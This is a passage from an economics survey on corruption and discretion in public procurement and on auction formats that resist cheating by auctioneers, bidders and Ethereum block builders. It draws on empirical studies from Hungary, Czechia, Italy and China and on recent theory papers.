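Suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 36, and each invitation costs the buyer 2. With n firms, the buyer pays an average price of 72/(n + 1). An honest official invites five firms, because a sixth would lower the price by only 1.7.

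If the bribe is a fixed sum, every firm adds it to its bid and the official has no reason to change the number of firms. If the bribe is a share of the price, the official gains from a high price and so has a reason to invite fewer firms. But this kind of bribe also raises every bid, so each extra firm saves the buyer more, and an official who still cares about the buyer's budget may invite more firms than an honest one would.

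| | Honest official | Takes 25%, values own money twice as much as the buyer's | Takes 40%, values the buyer's money twice as much as own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms invited | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Price | 12.0 | 19.2 | 17.1 |
| Cost of invitations | 10.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Official receives | 0 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Winner's cost | 6.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 |

An official who takes 25% and values a dollar in bribes at least four times as much as a dollar of the buyer's money invites only one firm.

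In the second column the buyer spends 5.2 more than with an honest official, but no value is lost, because the winner's cost is 1.2 higher and the invitations cost 2 less. Even an honest buyer invites more firms than is efficient, because it counts the lower price as a gain and ignores the profit that firms lose.

The model assumes that the invited firms are chosen at random, which understates the harm an official can do. A real official can invite friends and leave out the firm with the lowest cost. A legal minimum number of bidders, such as the five that European Union rules required for restricted tenders, does not prevent this if the official can fill the list with firms that do not intend to win, as seems to have happened in China.

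### Purchases that shrink to fit under a limit

Many countries require an open auction only for purchases above a certain value. In 2011 Hungary began to let public bodies skip the auction for purchases expected to cost less than 25 million forints, about $90,000, if they invited at least three firms. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, used this reform to measure how discretion affects prices and the choice of firm.

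An earlier version, *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017), gives detailed estimates from about 51,000 contracts, mostly for goods and services, awarded between 2009 and 2014. After the reform, the share of contracts awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5% to more than half. Unusually many contracts fell just below the limit, and unusually few just above it. For example, an agency that needed computers worth 28 million forints could choose the bidders if it ordered only 24.9 million forints' worth, which meant getting 11% fewer computers.

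This sorting makes it misleading to compare contracts just below the limit with those just above it. Corrupt or incompetent buyers may be the keenest to avoid an auction, and their contracts would have turned out worse anyway. Szucs corrected for this by looking at the purchases that still went to open auction. If their winners became more productive after the reform, the purchases that had moved out of open auction must have had unproductive winners. Few purchases far above the limit could have moved, so they show what would have changed without sorting.

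| Effect of discretion | Price relative to expected value | Productivity of winner |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts just below the limit compared with those just above | +9% | −32% |
| Corrected for sorting | +8% | −12% |
| Full model of buyers' choices | +6% | −10% |

Sorting therefore accounts for most of the gap in productivity but little of the gap in price.

Buyers chose to invite firms more often when one of the bidders had ties to the governing party. Szucs estimated from the size of the pile-up that buyers would give up an extra 25 percentage points of a contract's value for the right to invite if a connected firm was taking part. This is good evidence of favouritism but not of bribery, since a politician may help an ally without being paid.

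In Szucs's model, the limit transferred about 2% of the value of all the contracts from taxpayers to firms and also caused waste by raising the cost of production by about 1.6%. The best limit would have been about 6 million forints. It is above zero because buyers who want to avoid an auction shrink their purchases to fit under the limit, and a low limit keeps these purchases, which tend to be the least efficient, small.

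Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, found similar evidence in Czech construction contracts around the 2012 and 2016 reforms of the legal limits. Contracts again clustered just below the limits, and reducing officials' discretion lowered final prices.

### Firms with friends in office

In 2005 Viamont, a little-known Czech railway builder, won public contracts worth $25 million. Its owner became minister of transport the next year, sold the company and stayed on as a consultant to it. According to an early version of a study by Baránek and Titl, Viamont then won about $150 million of contracts in 2007 and 2008.

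A case like this cannot show whether the public overpaid. *The cost of favoritism in public procurement* (Baránek and Titl, 2024) links contracts to the political affiliations of firms' representatives. *Politicians on Corporate Boards and the Cost of Public Procurement* (Naked Capitalism, 2024), a column about the study, explains that the research compares prices from 2006 to 2018 according to whether the firm had an active connection to the party that controlled the buyer. A tie to a party that is out of power should bring no favours, but it is just as informative about the kind of firm that has one.

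An active connection raised the price by 6% of the estimated cost, and Baránek and Titl found no gain in quality to justify it. The extra cost was smaller on projects that the European Union helped to fund, where a higher authority checked the spending. This extra oversight should not have reduced the difference if connected firms simply charged more for better work.

Favouritism raised total Czech procurement spending by only 0.36%, which implies that the overpriced contracts made up about 6% of that spending. The estimate leaves out favours that firms obtained in other ways, such as by paying cash.

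The effect is far larger in Chinese land sales. In 2019 Chen and Kung reported that firms with ties to relatives of Politburo members, called "princeling" firms, paid less than half as much as other buyers for similar land nearby. Manso (2025), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, re-examined their data and found that almost a third of the 1.2 million rows were copies of other rows. Some may be real sales of identical plots, but many record the same sale more than once. Without the copies, the discount on plots within 500 metres of each other falls only slightly, from 57% to 55%.

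The comparison allows for the plot's size, official quality rating, use and method of sale. Merit is unlikely to explain the discount, because a better developer should be able to pay more for land. The discount was about 60% before the anti-corruption campaign and fell by about 14 percentage points after it began. Officials could gain from giving discounts without taking a bribe. Chen and Kung found that provincial party secretaries who gave them were more likely to win promotion.

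The difference between 6% and 55% probably has much to do with what was being auctioned. A contractor has to pay for labour and materials, and an inflated price stands out against the official estimate. A city can sell land for half its value and still make a profit, because it often bought the land cheaply.

### When discretion helps

Strict rules have drawbacks too. Open auctions take time, and an official who must accept the lowest bid cannot turn down a firm with a record of bad work. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo compared Italian public works on either side of a legal limit on officials' discretion and found that discretion made it more likely that the same firm would win repeatedly. Discretion did not worsen the results they could observe, and may have improved them.

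Repeat wins could reflect either trust or favouritism. In *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025) looked for favouritism by matching a confidential Italian security-service list of people suspected of corruption to firms' owners and senior employees, and to the officials who ran the tenders.

The working paper, first issued by Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues in 2020 and later revised, covers more than 200,000 tenders for buildings and roads between 2000 and 2016. Firms under investigation won 17% of the contracts. They were no more likely to win when officials invited the bidders than in open auctions, unless the officials invited fewer firms than the law required, in which case the firms' chance of winning was 1.9 percentage points higher. Their chance was 1 point higher in scoring auctions. The paper compares tenders held by the same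 public body, so these differences do not simply reflect corrupt towns using looser procedures.

By 2011 Italy had raised the limit for negotiated contracts from €300,000 to €1 million, and their share of tenders rose from 10% in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Officials invited too few firms in 17% of negotiated tenders, so the change put roughly 85 more of every 1,000 contracts into this risky group. That would add one or two investigated winners to about 170 per 1,000 contracts. Decarolis and colleagues estimate an even smaller increase, and they estimate that delays fell by 14%.

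Negotiated contracts also had higher initial prices, which Decarolis and colleagues attribute to better work. Buyers could be paying for punctuality, or partly for favours that were never investigated, since the list of suspects can only show corruption that somebody has noticed.

Another study of Italy is less reassuring. Baltrunaite and colleagues (2018), in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, examined municipal works between 2009 and 2013, when a reform widened officials' discretion. More contracts went to firms with a local politician among their shareholders or managers, and the winners were less productive. Both results can be true, because a firm can legally have a politician on its board and never come under investigation.

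VoxEU's *Public procurement*, a column on the same work, stresses that the effect of discretion varies with the competence of the public body. Decarolis and colleagues cite a study in which tighter rules went with better results only in countries with weak public administrations, and an experiment in which prices fell when power shifted from monitors to buyers. *Discretion and public procurement outcomes in Europe* (Hoekman and Tas, 2024) also warns that limits on discretion can raise costs, and links the benefits of discretion to effective government in data on 33 European countries.

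Competence does not fully explain why discretion looks worse in Hungary than in Italy. Szucs studied goods and services and measured prices and productivity, while Decarolis and colleagues studied construction, where delays are a major cost. Hungarian buyers also distorted the size of their purchases to avoid auctions, but Decarolis and colleagues found no sign of this in Italy.

In the Italian data, officials under suspicion were 2.9 percentage points more likely than others to choose the risky procedures, but public bodies with at least one suspected official used them 1.9 points less often. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that supervisors restrict discretion where they expect corruption, while corrupt officials use whatever discretion remains. A country that allows discretion mainly where it trusts its officials will see good results, but those results are a poor guide to what would happen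 if it allowed discretion everywhere.

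## 2020 to 2026: auction rules that the auctioneer cannot secretly break

Limits on an official's discretion need somebody to enforce them, and a bidder can bribe the enforcer too. Economists have therefore looked for auctions in which the auctioneer would gain nothing by cheating, even with nobody watching. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) defined this property precisely.

Akbarpour and Li study an auctioneer who cheats bidders so that the seller earns as much as possible, whereas a bribed auctioneer cheats the seller to favour a bidder. Rules that stop one kind of cheating do not always stop the other.

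### An innocent explanation for every bidder

In their model, the auctioneer telephones the bidders one at a time. Each bidder hears only their own calls, and learns only whether they won and what they have to pay. The auctioneer promises to follow certain rules, but can break them as long as every bidder's experience has an innocent explanation, meaning that it could have happened under the rules if the other bidders had different values. An auction is credible if the auctioneer cannot profit from such undetectable cheating.

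A second-price auction is not credible. If the highest bid is $100 and the second-highest is $60, the auctioneer can charge the winner $99 and claim that someone else bid $99. The winner cannot disprove it, and the losers pay nothing either way. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. They also cite a trade newsletter's report that some online sellers of advertising space raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

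Bidders in a second-price auction bid less if they suspect that the auctioneer will charge the winner's full bid, which hurts honest sellers. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all auctioneers cheat in this way. The winner then expects to pay the average of the two bids, as in a post-bid price cut where the auctioneer takes half the saving, so each bidder again bids two thirds of their value. A cheating auctioneer collects 0.44 on average and an honest one only 0.22, while an honest first-price auction would bring in 0.33. Consistent with this, Rothkopf and Harstad (1995) found in *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions* that an honest seller will not choose a second-price auction. In their other model, a trusted seller who cheats whenever cheating is profitable eventually loses that trust.

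A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what they bid and will not pay more. The auctioneer could sell to a lower bidder, but that would bring in less. Vickrey called this format "automatically self-policing" in 1961. Akbarpour and Li proved that every credible sealed-bid auction must work in a similar way, because if the same winning bid could lead to two prices, the auctioneer would always charge the higher one. When bidders are alike and only the winner pays, the first-price auction is the only credible sealed-bid auction that maximizes revenue.

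The ascending auction is also credible, even by telephone, where the auctioneer could easily invent rival bids. Auction houses such as Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids, known as chandelier bids. Suppose there are two bidders, values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one bidder has quit at 0.6, so the other's value is somewhere between 0.6 and 1. If the auctioneer invents a bid to push the price to 0.7, the remaining bidder quits a quarter of the time, so the expected revenue is 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, which is less than the 0.6 from selling immediately. In a sealed second-price auction, an auctioneer who saw a bid of 0.8 could charge 0.8 without risking the sale.

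This depends on the seller having set the best reserve price, which is 0.5 here. If there were no reserve and the rival quit at 0.3, the auctioneer could use fake bids to push the price to 0.5 and bring in 0.36 on average instead of 0.3.

Akbarpour and Li call their result a trilemma. An auction that maximises revenue can have at most two of three properties: it is sealed-bid, it is credible, and it is simple enough that bidders do best to bid their true values. First-price auctions are not simple, second-price auctions are not credible, and ascending auctions are not sealed-bid.

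The definition allows the auctioneer to have any goal, but the main theorems assume that the goal is revenue. An auctioneer who takes bribes can secretly break the rules of even a first-price auction. If the runner-up bribes the auctioneer to let them match the top bid, the auctioneer can tell the top bidder that somebody bid more. Unless the winning price is public, the top bidder cannot detect the lie. The ascending auction by telephone has the same weakness. If the rival quits at 0.6, the auctioneer can tell the seller that the bidding stopped at 0.4 and share the difference with the winner. Publishing the price would stop this, because the rival remembers accepting prices above 0.4.

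### When only the seller knows the cost

Akbarpour and Li assume that every bidder knows the best reserve price. Often it depends on something only the seller knows, such as how much a homeowner wants to move. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that in such cases even the best first-price auction is no longer credible.

In their example, two bidders each value an object at 1 or 2, with equal probability. Selling it costs the seller either 0 or 0.7. The rules of the seller's best first-price auction depend on this cost. If the cost is 0, each bidder may bid 1 or 5/3, and a bidder with a value of 2 bids 5/3. If the cost is 0.7, the seller accepts only bids of 2.

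Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3 (about 1.67). Under the rules, the seller would earn 5/3 whatever the second bidder does. Instead, the seller tells the second bidder that the minimum is 2, as if the cost were 0.7. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bid, so the seller earns 1.83 on average instead of 1.67. The second bidder cannot tell that anything is wrong, because a seller with a high cost would have said the same thing.

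Bidders who expect this trick bid less from the start, so the seller loses money by being unable to rule it out. In this example, the seller can avoid the loss by setting a minimum of 2 whatever the cost. That earns just as much on average, and it is credible because bidders can no longer learn anything from the minimum. The seller has no such option when costs and values can be anything between 0 and 1.

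The seller can also gain by lowering the minimum. Suppose there are three bidders, the cost is 0.7, and the first two have refused to pay 2. Asking the last bidder for 2 earns an average profit of 0.65. The seller can instead pretend that the cost is 0 and accept bids of 1 or more. A last bidder with a value of 2 does not know that the others have dropped out, and still bids about 1.86 to beat them. The seller's average profit rises to 0.73.

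The seller can almost always profit from one of these two tricks. Once it has heard from all but one bidder, it can raise the last bidder's minimum if it already has a good bid, or lower it if it has no acceptable bid. Banchio and colleagues prove that in any first-price auction that would be best for a trusted seller, the seller can profitably cheat with probability 1. Lowering the minimum also works in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts it.

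They also prove that no sealed-bid auction is both credible and as profitable as the best auction a trusted seller could run. If bidders are treated alike and only winners pay, the only credible sealed-bid auction is a first-price auction in which the permitted bids don't depend on the seller's cost and the seller may refuse to sell if the best bid is too low.

The loss can be small. In one of the paper's examples, two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.5. With a single minimum bid of 0.625, the seller averages a profit of 0.246. Also allowing bids of exactly 0.5, but nothing between 0.5 and 0.625, raises this to 0.263, because a low-cost seller accepts a bid of 0.5 and a high-cost seller rejects it. A seller whom everyone trusted could make 0.266.

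### Why the ascending auction survives

An ascending auction can use a different reserve for each cost and still be credible. In the first-price auction, the seller's trick is to keep one bid as a fallback while demanding more from the next bidder. This works because a submitted bid is final, but that also means the seller cannot return to the first bidder and ask for more. In an ascending auction the seller can return and ask for more, and this is worth more than the trick.

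Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cost is 0, and the first of two bidders has accepted a price of 0.6. The seller could demand 0.8 from the second bidder and sell to the first at 0.6 if the second refuses. This earns an average of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64. The seller earns more on average, 0.653, by honestly asking the second bidder to beat 0.6 and letting the two compete if the second agrees.

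The general proof is by contradiction. In an ascending auction, a bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever the seller says about costs or rivals. If a secret cheat raised the seller's average profit, the seller could announce it as the new rules, and nobody would bid differently. The new auction would then earn more than the best possible auction, which is impossible.

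Public announcements can restore the credibility of sealed-bid auctions. A first-price auction becomes credible if the seller publishes the reserve price before talking to anyone. A common deadline can be enough, as when an estate agent accepts bids only at noon on Sunday, because the seller then has no early bid to exploit. A second-price auction becomes credible if the seller publishes all the bids and bidders afterwards, as long as the seller cannot invent bidders. American and Canadian spectrum auctions publish this information. But published bids also help a cartel check on its members, as New York's highway auctions illustrated.

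### A test for secret deals

A seller who uses a public reserve can still strike a private deal with one bidder before announcing the reserve. Banchio and colleagues call an auction strongly credible if it is credible and no deal can benefit both the seller and one bidder while every other bidder's experience still has an innocent explanation.

The first-price auction fails this test. In their earlier example with a cost of 0, suppose the seller calls the first bidder before announcing anything and offers a choice of two bids. If the bidder bids 1, the seller will announce a minimum of 1 and follow the usual rules. If the bidder bids 1.48, the seller will announce a minimum of 2, and if the second bidder will not pay that, the first gets the object privately for 1.48.

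A first bidder who values the object at 2 would accept the deal. In the honest auction, that bidder pays 5/3 and wins three quarters of the time, for an expected profit of 0.25. Under the deal, the bidder wins half the time and gains 0.52 on each win, for an expected profit of 0.26. The seller's average revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.74. Both gains come from the second bidder, whose expected profit falls by 0.08. The object still goes to somebody who values it at 2, so no value is lost.

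An ascending auction with the best reserve price is strongly credible, but the test for this is narrow. It covers only deals in which the seller approaches one bidder before hearing from the others, and the bidder must prefer the deal to the honest auction under whichever seller's cost would suit that bidder best. More importantly, the seller is a party to the deal. When an agent takes a bribe, the favoured bidder pays less than the honest price at the seller's expense, so the test does not show whether an agent would agree to such a favour.

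### Leaked bids

The work on leaks is therefore closer to the problem of bribery. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, study a designer who cannot control which bidders see one another's moves. A leak might come from a bribed official, someone eavesdropping on a network, or a trader with a faster connection. Bidders may not know who sees what. An auction is leakage-proof if it has an equilibrium in which bidders ignore any leaked information, whatever the pattern of leaks.

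Seeing rivals' bids does not help a bidder in a second-price auction, because bidding their full value is best whatever the rivals have bid. In a first-price auction, however, a bidder who sees the best rival bid can gain by matching it. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum analysed this advantage, known as a last look.

The guarantee is limited because Häfner and colleagues require only that some equilibrium exists in which bidders ignore the leak. In a second-price auction, a bidder who has seen a higher bid knows they will lose, and they pay nothing whatever they bid below it. They could bid 0.79 against a rival's 0.8 out of spite, or bid zero in return for a payment.

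Leakage-proofness is also necessary. If an auction gives each type of bidder the same expected profit under every pattern of leaks, it must have an equilibrium in which leaked information doesn't matter. The proof considers very rare leaks in which one bidder sees everything. If that bidder could profit from the information, their expected profit would depend on the pattern of leaks.

The possibility of leaks also makes Dutch auctions different from first-price auctions, which are otherwise equivalent. In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer can ask one bidder at a time whether they accept the current price. The first acceptance ends the auction, so there is never a standing bid to leak.

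Porter and Shoham, in *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, had earlier paired the two dangers. They analysed a seller who reads the bids in a second-price auction and adds a fake one, and a bidder who reads the rival bids in a first-price auction. Each format is weak where the other is strong:

| Format | Cheating it resists | Cheating that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Invented rival bids | Leaked bids, a false minimum price, a post-bid price cut |
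| Second-price | Leaked bids, a price cut without the runner-up's help | An invented second bid |
| Dutch, one bidder asked at a time | Invented rival bids, leaked bids | A false minimum price |
| Ascending, by telephone | Invented bids, leaked bids, a false minimum price | A price cut, if nobody publishes the price |

The ascending auction does best, provided that the reserve is right, but it is the hardest format to use for large contracts. A public buyer who has to use sealed bids must therefore decide who is more likely to cheat. The second-price auction is safer if an official might sell information. The first-price auction is safer if bidders fear the buyer itself, or an agent whose pay rises with the buyer's savings.

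### Hiding the losing bids

Bidders may also want to keep their values from the auctioneer, who could use them in later sales or negotiations. To run a second-price auction, the auctioneer needs to know who has the highest value and what the second-highest value is, but not the exact values below that. Nakamura and Okamoto (October 2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, show that hiding these lower values gives the seller a way to cheat.

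Suppose three bidders value an object at 100, 10 and 1. The seller could start at 100 and work downwards, privately asking each bidder whether their value is at least that much. The first bidder says yes at 100. The second says yes at 10, which sets the price, and the questions stop. The seller never learns whether the third bidder's value is 9 or 1. But when the seller finds out that the price should be 10, they already know that the winner would pay up to 100. The seller can charge 100, and the winner cannot rule out that a rival also valued the object at 100.

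Starting at 1 and going up avoids this problem, because the seller stops before learning how much more the winner would pay. But the third bidder now says yes at 1 and no at 2, which reveals that bidder's exact value.

Nakamura and Okamoto prove that no set of private questions can do both jobs when there are at least three bidders and three possible values. The proof starts with the first question whose answer tells the seller anything. Suppose the seller asks the third bidder this question, and the other two both have the highest possible value, 100. The price is then 100, so if the third bidder's value is below 100, the seller must not learn what it is. The question can therefore only separate 100 from lower values. If the third bidder's value is 100, the seller now knows it exactly and can work out all their later answers without asking. The seller then questions the others, learns the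 true price, and sends the winner whatever messages fit the highest price the rules could produce.

With three bidders whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in small steps, the honest price averages about 50. A seller using the downward questions could collect about 75 if bidders keep answering truthfully, which they might not do if they suspected the trick. The theorem covers only fixed sequences of questions and leaves open whether random ones could do better.

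For the upward version, the seller must be obliged to sell. The questions must also follow a careful order, and each must come with a history of the earlier answers. Even then, a credible auction can fully protect at most two bidders. Telling everyone the price and the name of the bidder who set it restores credibility and hides the lower values, but it exposes one loser's value to all the rivals. Hiding losing bids would also deprive investigators of evidence, because most tests for leaks and rigged scores compare winners with losers.

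### When a bid contains the idea

All these results restrict what the auctioneer can do with a bid. Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer can misreport it to others, but must sell at that price or not at all. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) lets the seller read the bids and then make the chosen bidder a new offer, perhaps through another company. In a two-bidder first-price auction, a bid of 0.4 shows that the bidder values the item at 0.8. The seller can then ask for 0.8, and the bidder has no reason to refuse. The first-price auction is therefore credible under Akbarpour and Li's restriction, but not when the seller can make a new offer.

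A similar problem arises on Ethereum, a blockchain that records transactions in batches called blocks. Companies called block builders choose the transactions in each block and their order. Traders called searchers find trades that are profitable only at a particular place in a block, and send them to a builder in sealed bundles, each with a tip that serves as a bid. The builder sees the trade as well as the tip, so it can replace the winning bundle with its own copy and keep the profit. The searcher's trade then does not go through, and the searcher pays nothing.

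Adadurov and colleagues model a builder that copies searchers' trades with a known probability and can capture only part of a trade's value by doing so. Searchers can either make the ordinary first-price bid and accept the risk, or bid so much that copying is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a trade is worth 100, the builder could get 74 by copying it, and the ordinary bid would be 60. If the searcher bids 74, the builder gains nothing by cheating, and the searcher keeps 26 for certain. If the searcher bids 60, they keep 40, but only when the builder is honest. Bidding 60 is better as long as the chance of cheating is below 35%. The size of the ordinary bid doesn't depend on that chance, because the risk of cheating reduces the expected profit from every bid below 74 by the same proportion.

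Searchers with more valuable trades switch to the safe bid at a lower chance of cheating. The model assumes that they ordinarily bid a larger share of the trade's value, so they give up less profit by switching. If the ordinary bid were 70 instead of 60, the searcher would switch once the chance of cheating passed 13%. If a builder were certain to cheat, every searcher would bid safely, so searchers would pay more even though the builder never copied a trade. When a builder does copy a trade in this model, nobody gets the part of its value that the builder cannot reproduce, which is 26 in the example.

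Adadurov and colleagues then estimated how much builders could have taken. They used 2.2 million transactions from September 2024 to August 2025, which earned $168.5 million, including $101.3 million that went to builders as tips. They estimated how much of each kind of trade a builder could copy from the share of the value that searchers tipped on the most valuable trades. If the model is right, those searchers bid just enough to deter copying, so their tips show how much copying would yield.

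| Kind of trade | Tips paid ($ million) | Extra that copying could have yielded ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich: trading just before and just after someone else's order | 57.8 | 7.3 |
| Naked arbitrage: profiting from a price difference between exchanges | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Backrun: trading straight after someone else's transaction | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| Liquidation: closing out a loan whose collateral has lost value | 7.0 | 12.4 |

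The total in the last column is $49.4 million, or about 49% of the tips. It measures exposure by adding up, over all the trades, how much more a builder could have made by copying than by accepting the tip. Adadurov and colleagues did not estimate how often builders cheat, and the figure is not evidence that any builder did.

The figure also depends heavily on the model. High tips on valuable trades might reflect ordinary competition instead of fear of copying, in which case they are weak evidence of what a builder could reproduce. The estimate that a builder could capture 88% of the value of liquidations rests on only 4,759 trades. A small number of very valuable trades account for much of the exposure in naked arbitrage, which is odd, because in the model searchers with the most valuable trades bid enough to remove the builder's temptation to copy them. Builders could not have collected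 the whole sum for long, because searchers who noticed would have raised their tips or sent their trades elsewhere.

The differences between kinds of trade are probably more reliable than the total. Searchers already tip about 95% of the value of a sandwich trade on average, which leaves a dishonest builder little to gain. Liquidations attract few bidders, and the exposure averages about $2,600 per liquidation. Adadurov and colleagues conclude that changing the auction format would not solve the problem, because a builder can exploit what it sees under any format. They suggest limiting what the builder can see when it chooses the winner, or making copying more expensive or easier to detect and punish. Häfner and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that keep bids hidden during an auction and let bidders check the result afterwards.
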